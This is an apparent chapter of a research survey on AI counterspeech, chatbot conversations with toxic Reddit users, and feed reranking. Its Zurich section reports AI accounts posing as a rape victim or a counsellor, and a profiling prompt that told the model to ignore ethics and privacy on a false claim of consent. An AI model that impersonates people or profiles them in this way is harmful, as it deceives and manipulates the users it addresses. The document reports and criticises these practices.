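Screening the replies may also have distorted the comparison. Reviewers read all 1,282 replies before posting and rejected 406, 238 of them because the tweet was not hateful and most of the others because GPT-4's reply was poor, off-topic, controversial or factually wrong. The control group had no replies to judge, so tweets that were hard for GPT-4 to answer could drop out of the group that received replies but not out of the control group. Without reviewers, nearly one in five replies would have gone to tweets that were not hateful.

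Gennaro and colleagues saw a similar effect on readers in an experiment that used a different language, different kinds of message and no AI. Xenophobic tweets that received one of their first three messages got 0.9 likes on average, compared with 2.0 in the control group, although the difference was no longer significant after correction (p = 0.040 before and 0.080 after). Part of the difference arose because deleted tweets were counted as having no likes. Counterspeech may do more to discourage a hateful post's audience than to change its author's behaviour, but neither experiment's result is strong enough to establish this.

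### Replies that sound persuasive to other people

Bär and colleagues gave Llama-3 only the hateful post. A model might write better replies if it had more information about the conversation and the person it was answering. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (July 2026) tested this in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They took 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums on American politics and had Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, answer them in 36 ways. In some versions, the prompt included earlier messages in the thread or ten of the commenter's previous posts. In others, the researchers had trained the model further on existing counterspeech or on ordinary Reddit conversations.

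Nearly 4,800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then rated replies from seven of the versions. Among other things, they rated how likely each reply was to persuade the comment's author to become more civil. When raters saw only the comment and the reply, the version given both the thread and the author's earlier posts scored significantly higher on this question than the version given only the comment. When raters also saw the context, only the version given the thread without the earlier posts scored significantly higher than the comment-only version. Other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse.

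These ratings measure perceived quality, not behaviour. The raters guessed how somebody else would react, and Cima and colleagues state that they did not measure whether people who wrote toxic comments would change. The raters also agreed very little with each other. The results therefore don't contradict those of Bär and colleagues, and "more persuasive" in the title means that the replies seemed more persuasive to bystanders.

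The study is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong. The most tailored version combined both kinds of extra training with the thread and the user's posts. In that version, 91% of the replies did not ask the user to do anything differently or appeal to any standard of behaviour, and 9%, including some of the same replies, were toxic. Putting the same information in the prompt of the model without extra training did not cause these problems, so the training was responsible. Almost a fifth of the Reddit conversations used for training were toxic, and the model had learned to join in an argument instead of moderating it. An automated score based on word overlap and similar features still ranked this version among the best, so a developer who relied on that score could easily choose the wrong bot.

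Raters also thought the specially trained versions sounded more human but were less persuasive. They preferred the longer, more formulaic replies that were easier to recognise as machine-made. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI counterspeech fails because it sounds artificial, although bystanders may mind a robotic tone less than the person being corrected does.

### Accounts that look human

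Bär and colleagues offer that idea as one possible explanation of their results. They cite research in which people react badly to empathy once they recognise that a language model wrote it, and suggest that users may have noticed this about the replies and felt deceived. But their experiment did not test this, because they did not ask users who or what they thought had replied. They also designed the accounts so that people would not suspect a machine. They created each account at least three months in advance, gave it a gender-neutral English name, and used it to repost items from NASA and the sports channel ESPN and to post remarks such as "Just witnessed the most breathtaking sunset!"

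The stock messages came from the same kind of account, so if people detected a machine, they may have detected it behind both kinds of reply. A five-sentence appeal to compassion from a stranger could look at least as automated as a reply about the post itself. To test the explanation, researchers would have to send identical replies from accounts labelled as AI and from unlabelled accounts. Vuk and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their discussion bot, but their participants were paid volunteers who were not defending hateful posts of their own.

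Disguised accounts also raise the question of consent. Bär and colleagues had approval from an ethics board at LMU Munich. They argue that people consent to public replies when they accept X's terms of service, and that the replies served the platform's aim of reducing hate. At the end of the experiment, they told participants about it and let them withdraw their data, which 15 did.

This consent is weak, because people who accept the terms of service agree to hear from other users, but not to be the subjects of an experiment run through accounts with invented personalities. On the other hand, each person received one polite reply that any user might have written, and advance notice would have changed their behaviour. The earlier experiments also used disguised accounts, and Gennaro and colleagues bought about 900 followers for each of theirs to make them look authentic.

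A platform or forum that used such a bot permanently would have no experiment to protect, so it would lack the researchers' excuse for hiding that the account is a bot. Hiding it would also carry a practical risk. If Dana discovered that the sympathetic stranger who corrected her was the forum's software, she might stop believing any sympathetic stranger, including Ines.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

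In 2025, a dispute on Reddit showed how badly people can react to such a discovery. On the forum r/changemyview, which has 3.8 million users (Ho, 2025), people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. To test whether language models could change people's minds there, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling anyone (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). A hidden counterspeech bot works in much the same way, although these comments were persuasion rather than counterspeech, since the people they answered had not necessarily written anything hateful.

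The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. Some accounts claimed an identity that gave their arguments weight. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

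A separate model read people's posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. In its prompt, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, on the false grounds that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it was over, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. In statements quoted by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the topic was important enough to justify this. They also argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that users of this forum ask for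 arguments against their views. They had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. According to a journalist's account in the AI Incident Database, they also said that none of the comments argued for harmful positions.

Critics objected to the deception as well as the broken rule. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University pointed to the harm to the forum, which depends on people trusting that they are arguing with other people. The moderators objected that the accounts had impersonated people and that nobody had asked them first. They added that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed.

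The researchers' argument about disclosure is only partly convincing. If every AI comment had carried a label, the study would instead have measured how people react to a known AI. But the researchers could have asked the moderators for permission without revealing to users which comments were AI. They also didn't need false identities to find out whether a model can argue well. The false identities make the result harder to interpret, because some of the reported persuasiveness may come from a rape survivor's invented testimony rather than from the reasoning.

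The researchers' account of the profiling also conflicts with the plan they registered in advance. They said they had used only broad characteristics such as age and gender, but the plan instructed the AI to use personal information to make its arguments more persuasive, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Cima and colleagues also used people's earlier posts, and one of their best-rated versions relied on them. But they worked with public comments and showed the replies to paid raters who had consented. A platform that used this method on its own users would have to decide how much information a moderation bot may have about the person it is correcting.

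The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. When the moderators complained, the university replied that the project produced important insights at minimal risk and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Within days, Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. SWI swissinfo.ch reported that a data protection official was also concerned about the profiling.

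The experiment on X was much milder than the one on r/changemyview. Its accounts did not claim to have suffered anything, Llama-3 received only the post it was answering, and the researchers told participants about the study afterwards. But the people on X had not asked for a reply, whereas those on r/changemyview had asked strangers to challenge their opinions.

The Reddit moderators told Retraction Watch that they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who approach them beforehand. Foote and colleagues did ask for consent before their chatbot privately messaged people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit, so they could study only those who agreed to talk.

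## Private chatbot conversations with Reddit users who posted toxic comments

Unlike a public reply, a private conversation gives someone who wrote a hateful post room to explain themselves without an audience. Foote and colleagues tested such conversations on Reddit between August 2023 and April 2024, using bots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The bots identified themselves as bots, and the researchers did not pay participants. They compared people's behaviour on Reddit in the four weeks before and after. Many participants talked thoughtfully about how they behave online, and some said they would change. But the researchers found no significant difference in behaviour over the following month between people assigned to a bot and a control group.

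### Punishing offenders and repairing harm

Most moderation treats an abusive comment as a breach of the rules and punishes it by removing the comment or by muting or banning its author. Restorative justice, which schools, workplaces and criminal courts have also used, treats the comment as harm done to a person and aims to repair that harm. Xiao, Jhaver and Salehi (2022), in *Addressing Interpersonal Harm in Online Gaming Communities*, list three principles: meet the victim's needs, help the offender take responsibility and make amends, and involve the community in supporting both. They interviewed 23 moderators, victims and offenders from communities around the online game Overwatch. They found that punishment made offenders think about the penalty instead of the damage they had done, and that it did little for victims.

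The best-known restorative practice is a conference between victim and offender. A facilitator first meets each of them alone and asks what happened, who was affected and how, and what would repair the harm. The conference goes ahead only if both agree, and the facilitator asks the same questions there. In Dana's case, Marek would tell her how it felt to read that he should go back where he came from, and she might apologise. He could also take responsibility for calling her a greedy idiot.

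Few forums have anyone with the time or patience for these conversations, and talking to hostile users is draining. A chatbot does not get tired or offended, which is why Foote and colleagues thought it might make them practical. But their bot covers only part of the restorative process, because it talks to the offender alone. The victim gets no apology, and the community takes no part. The exchange most resembles the meeting a facilitator holds with an offender before a restorative conference, except that no conference follows. Foote and colleagues call their conversations "rehabilitative", which is more accurate than "restorative".

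ApoloBot, a bot that facilitates apologies on the chat platform Discord (*SnuggleSense*, 2025), comes closer to repairing harm. Doan and Seering (2025) present it as a case study in *The Design Space for Online Restorative Justice Tools* and caution that no single approach to repairing harm suits every case.

### From a removed comment to a private chat

The researchers wrote to the moderators of 58 subreddits, Reddit's self-governing forums. Four moderators were interested, some of whom ran more than one subreddit, and seven subreddits took part. The largest was r/aww, with 37 million members, and the smallest was r/unitedstatesofindia, with 464,000. The others were r/creepyPMs, r/futurology, r/india, r/socialskills and r/tifu. The researchers were given access to the moderation logs of all seven.

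If Dana had posted her reply to Marek on one of these forums, a moderator or an automatic filter would first have had to remove it. The software would then have sent the text to the Perspective API and continued only if the toxicity score was at least 0.7, or at least 0.85 if a filter had removed the comment and no human had judged it. Requiring both a removal and a high score was meant to exclude false positives.

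Dana would then receive an invitation through modmail, the channel moderators use to contact members. *Reddit Conversation Laboratory*, which describes the software, recommends this channel because users are more likely to see the message and less likely to report it as spam. The invitation introduced the bot as the work of researchers at two universities, linked to information about the study, and asked her to reply "yes" if she wanted to chat.

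The software randomly assigned users to a chatbot or to the control group only after they agreed. Both groups received a message explaining that the bot would contact them if they were chosen. The control group heard nothing more. The others received a private message with an opening question, and the language model then wrote every reply, with the whole conversation in its prompt. After fifty messages, the bot said that it had reached its limit.

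The double check did not exclude every doubtful case. Foote and colleagues published a random sample of ten comments that passed it. Most are plainly abusive, but one, which scored 0.91, seems to be a joke about pets or children who go away when rudely told to. Another, which scored 0.83, calls politicians stupid and says that people should get opportunities on merit. Several participants told the bot that their comment had not been toxic, or that the bot could not judge it without the context. Some of them may have been right, and the bot could not reduce toxic behavior in people who did not habitually engage in it.

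### A confrontational first wave and a gentler second

Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) accepted. The experiment ran in two waves because the first set of bots annoyed many of the people they talked to.

The first wave ran from August to December 2023 and used three bots. The researchers instructed the default bot to help people understand, kindly and with empathy, why their comment was inappropriate. The second bot also had to tell stories about the dangers of toxic comments and the benefits of changing. The third had to focus on community norms, and its prompt included the forum's rules and suggestions such as pointing out that most people never post anything toxic. The researchers tested the bots beforehand by playing difficult users, without knowing which bot they were talking to. The most common problem was that the bots behaved too much alike, so the researchers strengthened the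 instructions that set them apart.

All three began by quoting the removed comment and asking the person why they thought they had written it. Many people defended themselves by saying that the other person had deserved it or that they had a right to say what they liked. People also often complained that the bot was condescending, and they were especially resistant to stories and reminders of the rules.

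For the second wave, from December 2023 to April 2024, the researchers told the bot to be casual, friendly and nonjudgmental, and not to dwell on specific comments. The invitation no longer mentioned a removed comment and instead proposed a talk about how the person interacts on Reddit. The bot opened by asking either what makes online conversations productive or unproductive, or whether the person had ever behaved online in ways they weren't proud of.

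| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Agreed | 396 (20%) | 497 (9%) |
| Assigned to the control group | 91 | 249 |
| Assigned to a bot | 305 | 248 |
| Answered the bot's opening question | 272 | 185 |
| Hostile conversations, among those who answered | 29% | 11% |
| Reflective conversations, among those who answered | 12% | 34% |

The best conversations went further than the researchers expected. One participant described being raised to believe that anyone who doesn't push back is losing. Another wrote about loneliness, and about lashing out after strangers responded to requests for help with insults. A third told the bot that "this was cathartic itself to speak to" and promised to spread less toxicity. At the other extreme, someone asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?" Others tried to trick the bot into misbehaving, but its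 replies stayed calm, and they often gave up and left.

Conversations counted as reflective if the person thought seriously about their own behaviour, but some of these people saw no problem with it. One explained that they enjoyed venting from the safety of a keyboard, without real repercussions. Most conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side over about 21 minutes.

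The researchers did not randomly assign people to waves, so the improvement in the second wave may not be due to the gentler prompt. The second invitation attracted half as large a share of the people who received it, and they may have been easier to talk to from the start. Based on the figures in the table, if everyone who agreed had been given a bot, 1,000 first-wave invitations would have produced about 21 reflective conversations and 51 hostile ones, compared with about 23 and 8 for 1,000 second-wave invitations. A forum that switched to the gentler version would therefore avoid most of the hostility but gain hardly any additional reflection. That is what one would expect if the hostile people had simply ignored the milder invitation, although the new prompt may have helped too.

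The redesign also moved the bot further from restorative justice. A facilitator starts with what happened and who was affected, but the second-wave bot had instructions not to focus on the particular comment, so Dana could have talked to it about online manners without mentioning Marek.

### No significant change in the following month

Foote and colleagues then examined what people did on Reddit, comparing the four weeks before the comment was removed with the four weeks after. They measured:

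- the average Perspective score of the person's comments;
- the share of comments that scored at least 0.5;
- the number of comments across Reddit, and in the forum that had sent the invitation;
- whether the forum's moderators removed another of the person's comments (afterwards only);
- whether Reddit suspended the account (afterwards only, and only in the second wave).

None of the five bots significantly changed any of these measures, and neither did the bots in a wave combined. The conversations also did not drive people off Reddit, at least not in numbers large enough to detect.

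This null result is still compatible with a modest effect in either direction. In the second wave, people assigned to a bot were 0.2 percentage points more likely than the control group to have another comment removed, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.0 points less likely to 8.5 points more likely. In the same analysis, roughly 60% of the control group had another comment removed within the month, so the data are hard to reconcile with a bot that cuts this share to 45%, but compatible with one that cuts it to 55% or raises it to 65%.

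Even a modest reduction would be worthwhile because the tool costs so little to run. Twitter's request to reconsider achieved a 6.4% reduction. The same proportional reduction here would be about four points, which is well inside the interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, researchers would need around 2,400 people in each group, or more than 50,000 invitations at the second wave's acceptance rate.

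The measure is also crude. Someone who went from ten removed comments in a month to one would count as unchanged, and moderators remove comments for reasons other than toxicity. The average toxicity score would register smaller changes, but it showed no significant improvement either.

### People who never answered

The experiment could also have missed an effect because some people assigned to a bot never talked to it. About 96 of the 553 replied "yes" to the invitation but did not answer the bot's opening question. The study's "553 conversations" include these cases.

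The main analysis counts people who ignored the bot as treated. It is an intention-to-treat analysis, so it includes all 396 participants from the first wave and all 497 from the second in the groups to which the software assigned them. The control group also contains people who would have ignored the bot, but nobody can tell which ones. Removing such people from only the treated group would leave that group more cooperative and make the bot look more effective than it was.

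A fair comparison includes everyone assigned to a bot, but a quarter of those people in the second wave never answered, which dilutes the measured effect. If an unanswered question has no influence on anyone, the effect on those who did answer would be about a third larger than the average for the whole group. The confidence interval for those who answered would then run from roughly 11 percentage points less likely to 11 points more likely to have another comment removed. A useful effect among them could therefore be larger than the whole-group result suggests, but dilution cannot have hidden a dramatic one. For a forum deciding whether to install the bot, the whole-group figure is the relevant one, since some of its users would also agree to take part and then not answer.

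In the first wave, all participants, including the control group, had read in a message sent through the moderators' channel that an algorithm had flagged their comment as toxic. If that message alone calmed people down, it did so in both groups, and comparing them would not show the effect. The experiment measures what the conversation adds to removing the comment and sending the invitation.

### Willing participants and the people who stayed away

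Everyone in both groups had agreed to talk, so the comparison between them is fair. But nearly nine in ten of those invited did not take part, and the experiment cannot show how a conversation would have affected them. A forum could require users to complete the chat before posting again, but this would bring in people who would otherwise have declined, and they would probably be less receptive.

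Foote and colleagues suggest the softer incentive of reversing a ban or suspension for users who engage in good faith. This would probably bring in more of the persistent offenders, but it would also reward people for sounding sorry, so the bot would have to tell whether they were sincere.

### Why promising conversations might not change behaviour

Foote and colleagues suggest that one possible explanation for participants' remorse is that they wanted to look good. Participants knew that researchers had built the bot and would see the conversation, and the invitation had come through the moderators who had just removed their comment. Some may have said what they thought was expected. But many others were strikingly frank, and either admitted that they enjoyed being toxic or insulted the bot. Earlier research cited by the team suggests that people may also be more open with software than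 with a person who could judge them. The experiment cannot distinguish polite remorse from sincere remorse because it did not survey participants' attitudes before and after the chat.

Another possibility is that people meant what they said but failed to act on it (the intention-behaviour gap). Many participants told the bot they already knew their behaviour was wrong, so there was little benefit in a conversation designed to make them realise it. They also described the situations that provoked them, such as several strangers attacking them at once. Twitter's prompt reached people at such moments, but the chatbot conversation had usually ended by then.

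Foote and colleagues find one explanation "compelling", which is that the people who had good conversations were rarely toxic to begin with, so they had little room to improve. In support, they report that people with a more toxic history were more likely to have a hostile conversation. The predicted probability of hostility was 80.1 percentage points higher for people one standard deviation above the average in past toxicity than for people one standard deviation below it.

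Their regression table does not support that figure. The 0.801 is a coefficient from data that the statistical software had rescaled, not a probability. The unscaled coefficient is 0.321 for a one-point difference in average toxicity, which is the entire range from 0 to 1, and people's averages differ by far less than that. The two coefficients imply that past toxicity has a standard deviation of about 0.12. The comparison the researchers describe would therefore correspond to an increase of about 7.5 points in the probability of a hostile conversation, not 80. The link is statistically significant, but the whole model, including the forum people came from, explains less than 5% of the variation in hostility.

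Other results fit the explanation poorly. Past toxicity did not significantly predict whether a conversation would be reflective (p = 0.12), although the estimate was in the expected direction. If reflective people had mostly been rare offenders, they should also have had fewer comments removed afterwards. They were an estimated 13 percentage points more likely than other participants to have another comment removed in the first wave and 2 points less likely in the second, but neither difference was significant. Roughly 60% of the second-wave control group had another comment removed within a month, so there was plenty of room for improvement on that measure, even if some removals had nothing to do with toxicity.

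Foote and colleagues also considered whether the bots had helped some people and provoked others, so that the effects cancelled out. They found no sign of this, since neither reflective nor hostile conversations predicted a change in behaviour. Alternatively, people may have improved in ways the researchers did not measure, such as by being more helpful. Failure to follow through seems the most plausible explanation, because it relies only on what participants reported. But the experiment did not test it directly, and may have missed a small real effect.

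Among second-wave participants who answered, those who talked to a November 2023 version of GPT-4 did not behave significantly better afterwards than those who talked to the older model. Current models are far more capable than either, but that may not help, because the complaints were mostly about being lectured by a machine, and Foote and colleagues judged the bots to be skilled conversationalists already. If the difficulty is how people behave the next time they are upset, one good conversation may not be enough. The researchers propose asking people for specific commitments, sending follow-up messages, or mediating a conversation with the victim, which would restore a part of restorative justice that their bot left out.

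### Awards from people and from bots

Foote and colleagues approached people who had broken the rules and asked for their consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) instead gave unexpected awards, without asking for consent, to Reddit users who had done nothing wrong. They wanted to find out whether praise from a person or a bot would change what the users did next.

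Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments from twelve forums on subjects such as personal finance, books and science. They chose fairly inexperienced users and avoided sensitive topics. They randomly assigned each post or comment to a control group or to receive an award worth one dollar, which appeared as a badge. The award came from an account that looked human or from one that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop". A short message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery.

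People were more likely to send a thank-you message to the apparent human than to the bot. Over the next twelve hours, none of the eight kinds of award significantly increased how much people wrote. Those who won the bot's lottery made fewer contributions than the control group (p = 0.027), wrote fewer words (p = 0.009), and wrote in a less positive tone (p = 0.037).

The evidence for the apparent backfire is weak. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for multiple testing but reported uncorrected p-values. They compared eight kinds of award with the control group, so even a correction for a single outcome would require a p-value of about 0.006 for the strongest result, and none of the three results reaches that. The researchers acknowledge that a small positive finding, that people praised by a "human" for their moral integrity received more votes afterwards, is also no longer significant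 after correction.

The two experiments have different weaknesses. Oda and colleagues did not rely on volunteers, so their result is not limited to people who like talking to bots. But they deceived the recipients, since software also ran the "human" accounts and the praise was unrelated to what the person had written. They acknowledge this and plan to explain the experiment in a public Reddit post. They also cannot tell how many people noticed the award. They tested a badge and one sentence on ordinary users, which provides little evidence about whether a longer conversation could restrain an abusive user. In both experiments, people responded to the contact itself, with thanks or with confessions, but their later activity showed no reliable improvement.

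### A trial of private and public reminders

A trial registered as *Timely Feedback and Toxic Communication* (Au-Yeung and Liu, 2025) could fill some of these gaps. It takes place on a platform where people write software together and argue about it in comment threads. Every hour, the classifier Detoxify flags messages with a toxicity score above 0.5, and GPT-4o checks them to reduce false positives. The trial randomly assigns people to one of three groups the first time they send a toxic message. Some get a private reminder that the message may seem rude or disrespectful, some get a similar reminder publicly in the thread, and the rest get nothing.

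The design does not depend on anyone agreeing to chat, so it would include the sort of people who ignored the Reddit invitation. It would also show whether a correction works better in private than in public, which the Reddit experiment could not test because it had no public version. Au-Yeung and Liu planned to follow senders for six weeks and record both how toxic their messages were and how much code they wrote, so they could detect whether a reminder made people politer but drove good programmers away. They also committed in advance to correcting their main results for multiple testing and to analysing each person as part of the group the computer had assigned them to.

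The trial was due to stop after eight weeks, on 18 December 2025, or once each group had 500 people. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results, and Liu (2026) lists no paper under the trial's name in a CV dated 28 July. It is not yet known whether a brief reminder, private or public, changes what these senders write over the following weeks.

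## Reordering feeds so that people see less hostility

Reordering a feed, the stream of posts a platform selects for each user, reduces the number of people who see abuse. Reminders, public replies and private chats are instead meant to influence the person who wrote it. Until recently, researchers needed a platform's help to test reordering, because the platform controls the ranking. They can now test it with a browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser, like an ad blocker.

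*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide for researchers, explains the method. When someone opens X, the browser requests posts and X's servers send a batch in the order X has chosen. The researchers' browser extension intercepts the batch before it reaches the screen and sends it to their own server, which scores the posts, reorders them and returns them to the browser. In the experiments described below, the control group's posts also went through the researchers' server but came back in their original order, so the extra loading time could not explain a difference between the groups.

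### Five posts about the high street

Platforms usually favour posts they expect to attract engagement, such as likes, replies and shares. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to other groups, compared with a chronological feed.

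Suppose Dana's town discusses the road closure on such a platform, and each post has two scores from 0 to 10, one for expected engagement and one for hostility. The platform ranks posts by the engagement score alone, while the new order ranks them by the engagement score minus the hostility score.

| Post | Engagement | Hostility | Old position | New score | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
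| Marek calls Dana a greedy idiot | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Ines says foreigners should not get a vote | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Dana says the closure will ruin her bakery | 7 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| A resident tells the councillors to rot | 6 | 7 | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| A shopkeeper posts a map of delivery routes | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A neighbour who stops after three posts now sees the map instead of Marek's insult, although all five posts are still in the feed. The result depends on how much weight hostility receives. If it counted for only a fifth as much, Marek's insult would drop just one place. The result also depends on what the score measures. Ines's post stays near the top because it is polite and this score measures rudeness.

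A real extension receives the order of the posts but not the engagement predictions the platform used to produce it. Researchers therefore either move selected posts within that order or sort the batch by their own score.

### Less and more partisan hostility on X

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used an extension on X to test whether hostile political posts increase affective polarization (dislike of people in the opposing party). Their earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the design and the engagement results in detail.

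A small classifier first picked out the political posts. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The questions asked whether the post expressed:

- dislike of the opposing party's supporters;
- support for undemocratic practices;
- support for violence against opponents;
- support for undemocratic candidates;
- opposition to cooperation between the parties;
- distrust of people in general;
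- unwillingness to mix with the other side;
- a biased view of politically charged facts.

A post with at least four "yes" answers counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the researchers changed anything. This definition is narrower than toxicity, and "greedy idiot" would probably not qualify.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 and included 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Three days of unaltered feeds were followed by seven days of reordering. One part, with 727 people, compared a control group with people for whom the extension moved hostile posts lower in the feed. The other, with 529 people, compared a second control group with people who received extra hostile posts, which the researchers took from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

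The extension moved each post down by its position times its number of "yes" answers times ten. A post in third place with five "yes" answers therefore moved down 150 places, while half of the participants viewed no more than 94 posts a day. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first part, and the added posts raised it by 23% in the second.

Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The day after the experiment, people who had spent a week with a less hostile feed were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more hostility were 2.5 points colder than theirs. The researchers detected no difference in these effects between Democrats and Republicans.

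Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American affective polarization. That comparison makes a small effect easier to grasp, but also makes the effect sound more certain than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the calmer feed runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as predicted, and short surveys inside the feed showed similar shifts.

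It is less clear why a 23% increase in hostile posts had about as much effect as a 91% reduction. The extension drew the added posts from the most hostile ones available, so each may have had a larger effect. The estimates are also too imprecise to show how the effect depends on the number of posts.

Other changes were short-lived or too small to detect. People with the calmer feed reported 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale while they were scrolling, but neither difference was significant in the survey afterwards. The other attitudes the researchers measured, including support for partisan violence, did not change significantly after they corrected for multiple testing. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who did not work on the experiment, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade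 or build up over time.

The 2024 version reports no significant effect on visits to X, likes, reposts, or the number of new posts and replies. People with the calmer feed spent an average of 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 minutes in their control group (p = 0.10). The experiment does not rule out a real 10% drop in time spent, which would worry a company that sells advertising. But people who saw extra hostility also spent slightly less time on X than their control group, so both differences may be noise.

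### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested reordering on more people and for longer. It followed 9,386 American adults on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025, around the presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned people either to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives. Three had won a competition among research teams, and Stray and colleagues chose the other two.

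| Ranking | Change to the feed | Software used |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Experimental Perspective classifiers |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | Experimental Perspective classifiers |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied political stereotypes | GPT-4o chose the new posts, and a small classifier found the old ones |
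| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | GPT-4o mini rated the new posts, and a small classifier found the old ones |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets with varied politics, up to 15% of the day's feed | A text-matching model chose topics similar to those the user had been seeing |

Content is "bridging" if it might help people understand each other across a divide. In the stereotype ranking, an example might be a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California.

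Only the Challenging Stereotypes and Diverse Approval rankings used a language model that followed written instructions. Google built the Perspective classifiers from one of its language models, but trained them on human ratings to return scores, as older classifiers do. Only the two rankings that used Perspective reordered comments, where quarrels like Dana and Marek's usually take place.

### Slightly less polarized, slightly less satisfied

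Stray and colleagues measured polarization partly by the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other party. Averaged over all five rankings, the gap narrowed by 1.5 points. For someone who would otherwise have rated their own party 75 and the other party 25, the gap would shrink from 50 points to 48.5.

People became warmer toward their opponents but also cooler toward their own side. Stray and colleagues call the result similar to the 2.1-point change that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure covers only feelings toward opponents. In Stray and colleagues' larger experiment, feelings toward opponents must have warmed by less than 1.5 points.

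The main index, which also included how comfortable people were with having friends from each party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A random person with a reordered feed would be less polarized than a random person from the control group about 51 times in 100, compared with 50 if the reordering had no effect.

The effect on any one person is therefore tiny, but a platform could apply the rankings to all its users indefinitely. The last survey took place three to four months after the rankings began, so novelty alone does not explain the result. Stray and colleagues contrast the rankings with one-off measures against polarization, which shift feelings by an average of 5.4 points, though the shift may not last.

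Two of the five rankings had statistically significant effects by themselves: Add News (0.044 standard deviations) and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic (0.042). The other three estimates pointed in the same direction, but this agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be, because all five rankings shared a control group. If that group happened to be unusually polarized, every ranking would look good. Moving constructive posts up had no significant effect unless the software also moved toxic ones down. This suggests that moving toxic posts down matters, but the experiment could not reliably distinguish between the rankings.

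Researchers working with Meta had earlier tested changes to Facebook and Instagram feeds, including chronological order and fewer posts from like-minded sources, and found no effect on polarization. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the new rankings did better because they selected posts differently. A chronological feed can still be full of insults, and posts from the other side may be insulting too.

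The effect on engagement depended on the platform. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The researchers do not know why. Diverse Approval, unlike the others, reduced the time people spent on X. The extension recorded only desktop use, so it could not detect whether anyone had switched to a phone.

A survey index of users' good and bad experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, slightly more than polarization did. Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which added posts from accounts that users did not follow. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarization, but it also had the largest estimated decline in users' experience and did not improve their knowledge of the news. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic reduced polarization almost as much without a significant decline in experience,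 so it looks like the most promising of the five.

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would also apply on phones, less polarized users would share less divisive material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to what it ranks highly. These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment could not test them. Some writers might adapt by disguising their hostility, as Twitter users did with asterisks.

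### What people saw and what they wrote

The researchers recorded 196 million items that participants saw and 1.2 million posts and comments that participants wrote. They had planned to report the average toxicity of both but left this for a companion study, so the experiment does not yet show whether participants saw or wrote less abuse.

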